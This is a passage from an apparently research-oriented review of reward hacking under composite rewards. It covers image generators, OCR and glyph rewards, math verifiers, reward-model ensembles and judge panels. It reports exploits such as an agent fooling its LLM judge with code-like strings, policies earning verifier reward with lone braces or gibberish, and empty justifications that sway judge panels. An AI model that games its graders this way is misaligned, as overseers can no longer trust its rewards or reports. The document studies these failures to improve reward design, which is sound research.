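| Picture | HPS | Detector, group 1 | Advantage | Detector, group 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 1.0 | −1.34 | 1.0 | +0.53 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.0 | −0.45 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.0 | +0.45 | 1.0 | +0.63 |
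| D | 0.31 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 0.5 | −1.73 |

Only HPS matters in the first group, but it hardly matters in the second, where the detector's score varies much more. As the generator learns to include the requested objects, more groups resemble the first. This could explain how a module with a narrow range of scores came to dominate one with a wide range, although reward variance over the whole run would suggest the reverse.

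The tie rate was probably lower during training than in the test, where 143 of 202 pairs tied, because Hong and colleagues chose those pairs for their artifacts rather than for missing objects. Training groups can also contain more than two pictures, which makes a complete tie less likely.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether optimization exploits the least accurate module most. They measured how often four reward models agreed with people's choices between pictures, then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each model alone and on weighted sums of all four. CLIP measures how well a picture fits its caption, and ICT and HP are two of the other reward models. The last three columns give the share of pictures that scored higher on a module than the untrained generator's pictures did.

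| Module | Agreement with people | Trained on this module alone | Equal weights | CLIP and HPS at a quarter of the others' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| HPS | 72.9% | 88.3% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| ICT | 87.6% | 57.0% | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| HP | 88.5% | 90.3% | 52.1% | 57.2% |

The gains went to HPS rather than to CLIP, the least accurate model. HP was as easy to improve as HPS when it was the only reward, but it gained little when the rewards were summed, probably because of the size of the raw scores. Training on HPS alone raised its average by 0.0138, while training on HP alone raised HP by only 0.0022. Even with four times the weight, HP could add at most about 0.009 to the sum. CLIP doesn't fit this explanation well, because its average rose by even more than HPS's did, although fewer than half of the pictures improved in the combined runs.

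This training method passed the reward models' gradients back into the generator, so it doesn't involve GRPO's ties, but its results still agree with those of Hong and colleagues. HPS seems to have gained over the other modules because its score was easy to raise, and accuracy seems to have had little effect on which module gained.

A reward model's accuracy may still affect how much damage the gains do. Ba and colleagues argue that less accurate reward models are more prone to hacking, and their method drops such models when the pictures start to deteriorate. Human raters preferred the method's pictures to the HPS-trained generator's 74% of the time and to the HP-trained generator's 61% of the time. This suggests that training on the less accurate HPS gave worse results, though the raters did not compare those two generators directly.

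### Malformed objects as a shared blind spot

All four of Hong and colleagues' runs produced pictures with malformed objects, such as impossible tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body that merged into a bear's head. The detector can find a racket even if its frame is bent, and HPS rewards attractive colours. Neither reliably penalizes bad shapes, so their combined score doesn't either.

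Hong and colleagues' measurements suggest that training changed this problem little, although they describe it as a loophole that the policy exploits. On EvalAlign, a benchmark on which a vision-language model judges how faithful pictures are to reality, the untrained small model scored 0.764 and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. If the policy had been earning reward by deforming objects, these scores should have fallen much further. More likely, the modules gave little reward for improving the shapes.

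To fill the gap, Hong and colleagues built another module, ArtifactReward, from an existing vision-language model. They began by asking the model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly rewrote the question, using the model's errors on about 200 labelled pictures, and kept the versions that worked best. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers, the score is

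$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward was right 161 times and wrong 39 times, with two ties. Adding it to the rewards had these effects on the small model's WISE scores:

| Training reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
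| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

Realism rose in every run. Aesthetics fell only in the runs that included HPS, probably because the images lost some of the bright colour that HPS had encouraged. The larger model showed a similar pattern. In its combined run, realism rose from 0.570 to 0.647 and aesthetics fell from 0.676 to 0.588, while in the ORM run aesthetics fell by only 0.014.

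The small model's EvalAlign scores also rose, to between 0.876 and 0.930. But all these benchmarks use AI models as judges, and their results don't entirely agree. On another benchmark, the larger model's combined run scored slightly lower on perceived quality with ArtifactReward (0.456) than without it (0.462).

ArtifactReward's effect is further evidence about how modules influence the generator. In the four pairs for which Hong and colleagues report scores, ArtifactReward's scores for the two pictures differed by 0.35 to 0.57, while HPS's differed by 0.0015 to 0.062. Like HPS, ArtifactReward rarely gives two pictures the same score, but it is much more accurate. A module with fine-grained scores can evidently steer the generator away from artifacts as well as towards garish colours.

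### Detectors as the only reward

A generator can learn a lot about composition from a detector, even if the detector scores many images as ties. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* examines a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with *Flow-GRPO* on a detector-based reward. The reward averages partial credits for the number of each object, its colour and its position relative to other objects.

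The generator put two objects in the requested arrangement in 16% of its pictures before training and 94% afterwards. On 31 of the 100 arrangement prompts, the untrained generator had failed in all 32 attempts, and the trained one succeeded 93% of the time. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so its successes must partly have carried over from other prompts. However, these success rates come from the same detector, and no human raters checked them.

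The detector's categories also influenced what the generator drew. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original generator drew a toy, which got no credit because the detector classified it as a teddy bear. After training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the generator still drew a toy. Without the penalty, it learned to draw a purple animal, which passed the detector every time. But every picture now had the same pale background, and different random starting points led to nearly identical compositions. Training without the penalty also lowered the success rate for "a white sandwich" from 28% to 3%, while training with it raised the rate to 84%.

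Even with the penalty, the average visual distance between pictures for the same prompt dropped by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, with the largest drop for spatial arrangements. Some of this loss of variety is unavoidable, since failed pictures add variety and having fewer of them reduces it. But none of these modules penalizes repetition, which was also true of the modules in the earlier bread shelf example.

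Detail can disappear in the same way. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1, another image generator, on a similar detector reward. The detector score rose from 0.62 to 0.89 as the pictures turned into almost flat drawings. They then scored the pictures from 1 to 5 with UnifiedReward, a model not used in training. The style score fell from 3.24 to 3.09, but the score for matching the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45. The prompts described only objects, so a flat drawing of the right objects still matched them. A held-out grader doesn't help if it measures the same narrow property as the reward.

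### Text readers and oversized letters

Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 on an OCR reward, and its score rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The generator learned to make the lettering huge and upright, which often made everything else in the image worse. In one case, a giant banner replaced the map.

The text reader's mistakes help to explain why. In one picture, people could read the slanted lettering and found it correct, but the text reader gave it only 0.50. An error like this doesn't give the policy undeserved reward, but it can still distort the policy because the text reader's failures depended on style. If a slanted sign earns 0.50 and an equally correct upright one earns 1.0, training will favour upright signs.

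To test whether the higher score meant better pictures, Wang and colleagues had 21 people compare pictures from the untrained generator and three trained versions. One version was trained with GDRO, their own method, which learns from pictures generated in advance. The other two came from an earlier and a later stage of training with *Flow-GRPO*.

| Version | OCR score | Chosen for best quality | Chosen for best match to prompt |
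|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| *Flow-GRPO*, earlier | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| *Flow-GRPO*, later | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |

Survey participants judged the trained versions tied on text accuracy in 82.6% of verdicts. The last rise in the OCR score, from 0.87 to 0.95, brought little visible improvement, while the share of wins for quality halved. The survey used only 20 sets of pictures, but these differences are large. The GDRO and earlier *Flow-GRPO* versions had the same OCR score but very different quality, so the score doesn't measure how much harm the training has done.

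A better text reader would remove some of the pressure towards upright letters, but it wouldn't reward the rest of the scene. *The Image as Its Own Reward* takes a more direct approach and adds a second module that measures the picture's similarity to a good reference picture. The reward is

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{similarity}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. In 85.3% of comparisons, human raters found the results more attractive than those of training on OCR alone. Unlike the bread detector or the sign reader in a typical composite, the similarity module gives the policy a reason to keep everything that the other modules ignore.

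### Readers that correct malformed letters

OCR can also give letters too much credit. The usual reward is the edit-distance score, which for a target of $N_t$ characters and a transcription that needs $N_e$ edits is

$$S = 1 - \frac{N_e}{N_t}$$

The formula uses only the transcription. Suppose a generator writes BREAD on a sign with an extra bar on the E. A reader that corrects the letter returns BREAD, so $N_e = 0$ and $S = 1$. A reader that marks the E as malformed returns one wrong character, and the score is 0.8. Readers also tend to skip smeared or blurred text, so a smeared line of gibberish under the sign might not lower the score.

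In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well various text readers detect malformed characters. On whole English images, three OCR systems had an F1 score of zero, partly because OCR systems are built to output text, not to describe its shape. F1 combines the share of real faults that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. General-purpose models that could be instructed to look for faults did little better, and GPT-5 scored 0.17.

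Zhu and colleagues then trained two vision-language models to transcribe text and mark every malformed character. These scored 0.86 and 0.87 on the same test. They turned the marks into a quality score,

$$S_Q = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P}\right)$$

where $N_a$ of the $N_P$ characters in the picture are malformed. With one malformed character in ten, the score is 0.5, and with two in ten it is zero. The reward gives equal weight to this score and to a second one for writing the right words.

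If readers are so insensitive to shape, an ordinary OCR reward might be expected to leave the letters malformed. For English, it didn't. The table gives the share of characters that Zhu and colleagues' model considered well formed:

| Generator and language | Before training | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, English | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| FLUX.1, English | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
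| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 |

For FLUX.1, the OCR reward cut the share of malformed characters from 33% to 2.4%. Many of the original letters were presumably too malformed for the OCR model to recognize, so fixing them raised the reward. The only malformed characters left were ones it could still recognize. The TextPecker reward removed half of these, but TextPecker also did the scoring, which probably overstates the improvement.

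### Why Chinese is harder

For Chinese, the OCR reward removed only about 30% of Qwen-Image's malformed characters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEXTVERIFIER* that a badly drawn English letter often changes the word, so the OCR system reports an error. A Chinese character may have a dozen strokes, and if one is missing, it usually still looks more like the intended character than any other. In one of their examples, an OCR system assigned more than 99% confidence to a clearly wrong character.

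TEXTVERIFIER takes the intended character as given and checks only whether the picture shows it correctly. It measures the distance from the drawn character to the nearest of ten typical examples of the real one. A small distance gets the full score, and the score falls to zero as the distance grows. On a test set of 7,358 characters, of which people had marked 642 as wrong, it found 86% of the errors, and 83% of the characters it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.84, while the best for OCR confidence was 0.53, even with the cut-off chosen on the test set.

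As a reward, Chen and colleagues combined it with ordinary text recognition:

$$R = 0.8\,G + 0.2\,N$$

Here $N$ is the edit-distance score, and $G$ is 0.9 times the average mark of the characters plus 0.1 times the lowest mark. If one character in a 40-character text gets zero and the rest get full marks, the average is 0.975 and $G$ is 0.8775. That one character lowers $G$ about five times as much as it would lower a plain average.

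Qwen-Image was trained on three different rewards. Glyph accuracy is the share of characters that TEXTVERIFIER marked correct, and the last two columns show separate measures of variety and aesthetics.

| Reward | Glyph accuracy | Variety | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.202 | 0.665 |
| Recognition only ($N$) | 0.822 | not reported | not reported |
| TextPecker | 0.919 | 0.165 | 0.629 |
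| Full reward ($G$ and $N$) | 0.915 | 0.175 | 0.633 |

Rewarding text recognition alone improved glyph accuracy by one percentage point, compared with ten for the full reward. The result for the full reward is somewhat circular, since TEXTVERIFIER was used both to train the generator and to judge it. But the version trained with the TextPecker reward, without TEXTVERIFIER, did just as well, so a reward sensitive to strokes probably does improve them.

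Training with an OCR reward removed only about 5% of the errors in Chen and colleagues' experiment, compared with 30% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the same generator. The two teams used different judges, and Chen and colleagues trained only on prompts with at least 35 characters of text, so it's hard to say how much an OCR reward helps in general.

The specialized modules also have weaknesses. On Chen and colleagues' test set, more than half of TextPecker's alarms were false. Zhu and colleagues found that their model fails mostly on heavily stylized lettering, where decorative flourishes are hard to tell from mistakes. A generator trained on such a module might switch to plain fonts, just as FLUX.1 switched to upright letters. The loss of variety shown in the table is consistent with this, but training on rewards often reduces variety anyway.

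### Exploited rewards and rewards that fail to teach

The oversized letters and the malformed Chinese characters both come from OCR rewards, but only the oversized letters are reward hacking in the strict sense. In that case, the reward was higher for the worse picture, so training made the pictures worse. The malformed characters were a fault the generator already had, and it kept them because the reward was often the same for good and bad versions.

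*Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) shows a malformed Chinese character that received opposite scores from two graders. An OCR system read it as a different character and scored it zero, so the generator could correct one part of the character and still earn nothing. A vision-language model inferred the intended character from the surrounding text and gave it full marks, so correcting the character could not raise the score. In both cases, the reward would give GRPO no way to distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one.

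To give partial credit, they trained a model to describe each character as a sequence of components and spatial relations, such as one component to the left of another, and to compare this with the correct sequence. The malformed character received 0.22. Training Qwen-Image on an equal mix of this reward and an ordinary OCR score raised its share of well-formed characters to 0.979, compared with 0.953 for OCR alone and 0.973 for the TextPecker reward. These shares were measured with TextPecker, so the best result came from a generator that had not been trained on the model scoring it.

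Adding more general modules doesn't have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen-Image on OCR, a preference model and an aesthetic model, weighted 7:1:2. The share of well-formed Chinese characters rose from 0.922 to 0.944. When they replaced the OCR score with TextPecker's two scores, the share reached 0.970. The preference and aesthetic models were meant to protect the look of the whole picture and apparently gave little guidance about individual strokes.

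A check for malformed letters may affect training even if it has little weight. *TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to answer eight yes/no questions about the text in a picture. Seven cover missing text and wrong words or letters, and one covers badly misshapen characters. The reward is the share of questions that reveal no defect, so a perfectly spelled sign with badly misshapen letters still earns 0.875. But if every picture in a group has the right spelling, only the question about shape separates their rewards, and GRPO will amplify that difference just as it amplified small differences in HPS.

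Training on this reward improved the text accuracy of two generators, as measured by an OCR system not used in training. That system might well overlook misshapen letters too, so the more useful evidence is a survey in which people preferred the lettering of the GRPO-trained generators to that of the originals.

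## Exact checks combined with model judges, and panels of judges

Developers who train AI agents often combine exact checks with a language model judge. The exact checks cover whatever a program can compare, such as the address on an email, and the judge covers free text. The judge seems to be the module that a policy would exploit first, because its verdict depends on wording.

### A phone assistant that fooled its judge

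*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that act as phone assistants. The agent works on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, calendar and contacts. For each task, a human annotator has recorded the smallest set of "write" actions (those that change something or send a message) that solves it. The agent can take any number of read actions.

The grader first checks that the agent used the same write tools as the annotator, the same number of times. It then tries to match each of the annotator's actions to one of the agent's. Exact checks compare details that allow no variation, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the email's body, a judge (Llama 3.3 70B) reads the task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent. Further checks cover the order of the actions and, in some tasks, their timing. The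 agent succeeds only if every action is matched, so passing one check cannot make up for failing another.

In Search tasks, the agent has to find information, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. The only write action is the message that gives the answer, so the exact checks confirm little more than that the agent sent one message and changed nothing else. The judge decides whether the answer is right.

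When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this grader as a reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit the judge in Search tasks by putting strings resembling program code in its messages. The strings became more complex as training went on. In one task, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it could now count the events, then added a long series of template commands with nested conditions. The judge accepted the message even though it never named a contact.

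Froger and colleagues say that the code overwhelmed the judge, but they did not investigate further. The commands in the example refer to events, attendees and a "most common contact", so they look like steps for finding the answer, and the judge may have mistaken those steps for the answer. The same language model was also lenient in another test, where it received all the grading criteria and judged whole runs by itself. Only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with 99% for the full grader.

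The remedy was to ask the judge a second question, a "style" check that is the same for every task. This stopped the exploit, and Froger and colleagues report that it prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments. The check presumably works because the message now has to look like an ordinary reply as well as pass the comparison with the right answer, and the judge can easily reject an ordinary reply that has the wrong name in it.

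### Did the pressure move to the softer module?

The agent exploited the judge rather than the exact checks, and repairing the judge ended the exploit. But in Search tasks, the soft judge was almost the whole grader, so the agent had little else to exploit. The case shows that a policy can learn to fool such a judge, but not that it would target the judge rather than the exact checks when it must pass both.

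Other Gaia2 tasks would be a better test. If the task is to reply to a particular email, a message full of code still has to go to the right person in the right thread, so fooling the judge saves the agent less work. Froger and colleagues describe the exploit only in Search tasks, as one would expect if exact checks make it less useful elsewhere, but they give no exploit rates or training curves for any type of task.

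The full grader's 99% precision was measured on 450 hand-labelled runs. Agents using various existing models produced those runs, so they provide little evidence of how the grader performs on the outputs of a policy trained to satisfy it.

### Rule-based and model-based verifiers in mathematics

In mathematics, an exact check and a model can both examine the same final answer, so researchers can compare their accuracy directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and then trained policies on the results.

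A rule-based verifier compares the policy's answer with a reference answer using hand-written rules of equivalence. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is close to 100%. Its recall, the share of right answers it accepts, is lower because the rules don't cover every way of writing an answer. For example, one rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. Hugging Face's verifier had a recall of about 94% on the DeepScaleR problem set, 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 and only 47% on a set of general science questions.

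To recover some of the correct answers the rules had wrongly rejected, Huang and colleagues added a language model that judges only the answers the rules reject. This hybrid accepts an answer if either module does. The Gaia2 grader instead requires every check to pass, so its exact checks limit what a policy can gain by fooling the judge. The hybrid's exact check provides no such protection, because any wrong answer that fools the model earns full reward.

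They tried several models in the second role, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the same model after they had fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct verification, and general-verifier, which came from another team. They then used each hybrid as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The precision and recall in the table are averages over four data sets and cover only answers that the rules had rejected. The next column gives the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows how often the judge model accepted an "empty symbol", such as a lone opening brace, as a correct answer.

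| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's score | Empty symbols accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | n/a | n/a | 55.0 | n/a |
| Rules + original small model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | 23.6% |
| Rules + fine-tuned small model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 29.5% |
| Rules + general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 5.9% |

Fine-tuning made the small model a more accurate verifier but a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while the reward from GPT-4o, the held-out grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

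The same thing happened on two other data sets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.5, against 58.7 with rules only and 60.6 with general-verifier. On the science questions, accuracy on a separate test fell from 36.4% to 35.9% after training with the fine-tuned verifier, while training with rules only raised it to 41.4%.

### How a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

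Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 answers, half of them right. At the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues measured on DeepScaleR, the rules alone would reject about 33 right answers and accept about 2 wrong ones. Adding the fine-tuned model would change this to about 14 right answers rejected and 8 wrong ones accepted. The hybrid would make fewer errors overall, about 22 instead of 35, but it would give undeserved reward to more than three times as many wrong answers.

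The fine-tuned verifier had a weakness on a kind of answer that the accuracy test barely covered, and training led the policy to produce that kind. The test answers came from a model's attempts to solve the problems, so hardly any would have consisted of a single brace. Even eight wrong answers in a thousand would have done limited damage if the policy had kept producing the kinds of answers in the test.

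This doesn't mean that accuracy makes a verifier exploitable. The model xVerify-3B-Ia had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78 on the answers that the rules rejected, and it accepted empty symbols only 0.2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Unlike the other models, xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can steer written reasoning, for example by starting an answer with a confident claim that it is correct.

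The success rate of deliberate attacks doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will learn to hack the judge during training either. The original small model accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the fine-tuned version, but the policy trained with it showed no sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. They trained with the original model on only one data set, so the lack of hacking may also be partly luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the fine-tuned version's failures, because it failed on all three data sets.

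Model-based verifiers can still be worth the risk. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based verifiers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger, because stronger policies solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier is very important when the training answers are hard to verify.

### Ranking answers only within groups

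A developer can also use a model's scores without letting them override the exact check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes HERO, which combines a rule-based verifier with a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer on a continuous scale. The verifier first sorts the answers to a problem into accepted and rejected groups. The reward model then ranks the answers within each group.

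Let $q$ be the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest score in its group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta q & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the setting for problems with easily verified answers, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never cause a rejected answer to rank above an accepted one.

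In an example with invented scores, the verifier accepts answers A and B and rejects C, D and E, but the reward model likes C best:

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | HERO reward | Advantage among all five | Advantage if A and B are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.05 | +1.32 | n/a |
| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.95 | +1.12 | n/a |
| C | Rejects | 9 | 0.05 | −0.70 | +1.31 |
| D | Rejects | 4 | −0.01 | −0.83 | −0.20 |
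| E | Rejects | 1 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −1.11 |

If the two scores were simply added, C would earn 9 and A only 7. With HERO, training discourages C as long as the policy also finds an answer that the verifier accepts.

The last column shows a gap in the protection when the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, because the reward model alone then determines the ranking. Standard GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives C nearly the same advantage as the best accepted answer had before. This helps if C is a correct answer in a form the rules don't recognize, but if C is a persuasive wrong answer, training reinforces it.

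Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each module alone and with HERO. They used three sets of 2,000 problems: one with answers the rules could verify, one with answers they couldn't, and one with a mixture. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily verified answers and on two with hard-to-verify answers, which GPT-4o judged.

| Training problems | Benchmarks | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
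|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Before this training, the model scored 48.2 on the easy benchmarks and 47.1 on the hard ones. HERO did best in every row. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but this added only 1.2 points on the easy benchmarks.

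The combining rule made a larger difference than the size of the reward model. With easily verified training problems, weighted sums of the same two modules scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy benchmarks, depending on the weights, and two of the three sums did worse than the verifier alone. Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised HERO's score only from 62.0 to 62.8.

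The reward model was easy to exploit when used alone. On problems with answers that were hard to verify, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to more than 30 within 100 steps. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, one of the easy benchmarks, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The 55.1 in the table must therefore come from an earlier point in training. On problems with easily verified answers, training on the same reward model was stable, so how easily a policy can exploit a module evidently depends on the training problems too.

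Here the less accurate module was also easier to exploit. On a test set of hard-to-verify answers, the reward model was right at most 75.6% of the time, depending on the pass mark. The best rule-based verifier was right 83.7% of the time and accepted no wrong answers.

It is less clear how well HERO prevents such a collapse. Tao and colleagues show that a HERO run remained stable for 300 steps, but the problems were easy to verify, and the reward model by itself was also stable on them. With hard problems, the verifier often rejects every answer, so the reward model has much more influence. HERO's lead over the reward model was smallest on hard problems. A further experiment suggests that HERO needs some of this influence. Ranking only the rejected answers improved accuracy on the easy benchmarks from 59.4 to 61.4, while ranking only the accepted ones improved it to 60.3.

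### Ensembles of reward models

Without a usable exact check, a developer might add more judges, hoping they will make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models trained on human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again varying only the seed, for tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

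The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples. But two reward models that came from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Their flaws differed despite their similar accuracy, and an ensemble needs members with different flaws.

Each ensemble had five reward models of 3 billion parameters each, built either from the same language model or from five different ones. In one experiment, the policy generated 64 summaries or 32 replies, and the ensemble picked the best. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored that pick above an ordinary output of the same policy.

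| Reward | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same language model, average score | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same language model, minimum score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different language models, average score | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different language models, minimum score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Ensembles helped, especially those with more varied members. Taking the minimum score instead of the average requires an output to satisfy every reward model, but it also means that one unduly harsh model can give a good output a low score, and it discards the information in the other four scores. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the average did better in every comparison. With the smallest reward models, the minimum did slightly better on summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1%.

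Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward than choosing among 64 samples does. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging five varied reward models reduced the resulting damage but did not prevent it. When they cut the penalty for drifting from the original model to a tenth while training on the smallest reward models, the larger model's score for the summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the average of five.

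Some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. In conversations, the share of replies containing a list rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50% for the policy trained on an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Taking the minimum score would help little against such exploits, because all five reward models give them high scores.

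Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to disagree about borderline examples that resemble their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A held-out grader may do the same. The larger reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, revealed less hacking than PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on those preferences.

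### A panel of four language models

The reward models in those ensembles had the same design and preference data, so a more varied panel might do better. Rentschler and Roberts used four language models from different developers in the experiment described earlier as an example of a shared blind spot, in which accuracy fell while reward rose. One judge was the policy itself, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and the other three were fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. Each judge read a solution to a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the reference answer.

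If judge $j$ gives the answer "Yes" a probability of $p_j$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p_j$$

Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities makes it hard for three high scores to offset one very low score. If three judges give probabilities of 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had given 0.29. The rule is therefore a compromise between taking the average and taking the minimum.

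With a single judge, the policy's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty justifications, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked. With the panel, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, even though different developers had built the judges.

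### Why shared errors defeat a panel

Suppose each of four judges accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the policy earns a reward only if all four accept. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts one wrong answer in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2% of wrong answers contain a phrase that fools every judge. On the other 98%, each judge errs independently 8.2% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The panel now accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 200 times as many as before:

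| Number of judges | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, shared phrase | Share of accepted wrong answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 99.8% |

A hundred judges would still accept 2%. In this example, the correlation between any two judges' errors is only 0.18, so a developer who measured it before training might think the panel was diverse enough.

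Training makes the problem worse. A group of 16 wrong answers has a 28% chance of including at least one that contains the phrase. If exactly one does and the panel rejects the rest, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, and the policy becomes more likely to use the phrase. As the policy uses the phrase more often, the panel's error rate rises far above 2%, and the judges' errors become almost perfectly correlated.

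The last column of the table shows that adding judges concentrates the undeserved rewards on answers with the shared phrase. Those answers get only a fifth of the undeserved rewards with one judge, when the rest go to various other mistakes, but nearly all of them with four. The panel gives far fewer undeserved rewards at first, which can delay hacking, but nearly all of those that remain push the policy towards the same exploit. The same arithmetic applies to rubrics where one judge scores every criterion, and to stacked security defences with a common flaw.

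An exact check is useful here because its errors depend little on how persuasive an answer sounds. Rentschler and Roberts found that even a few exact checks could help. When they showed a single judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems, the policy's accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward probably helps too. If a judge shown the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2, compared with −0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The policy has no information about which problems the judge has answers for, so an empty justification could incur a large penalty on any problem.

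## Medical and science answers scored on rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have no short answer that a program can check. Developers often grade answers to these questions with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each criterion. For a question on blood changes in pregnancy, the criteria might be that the answer says plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, lists three symptoms of anaemia and advises seeing a doctor. A rubric is therefore a composite grader with many small modules, one for each criterion. But the same model usually judges every criterion, so a flaw in that model can affect all the modules at once.

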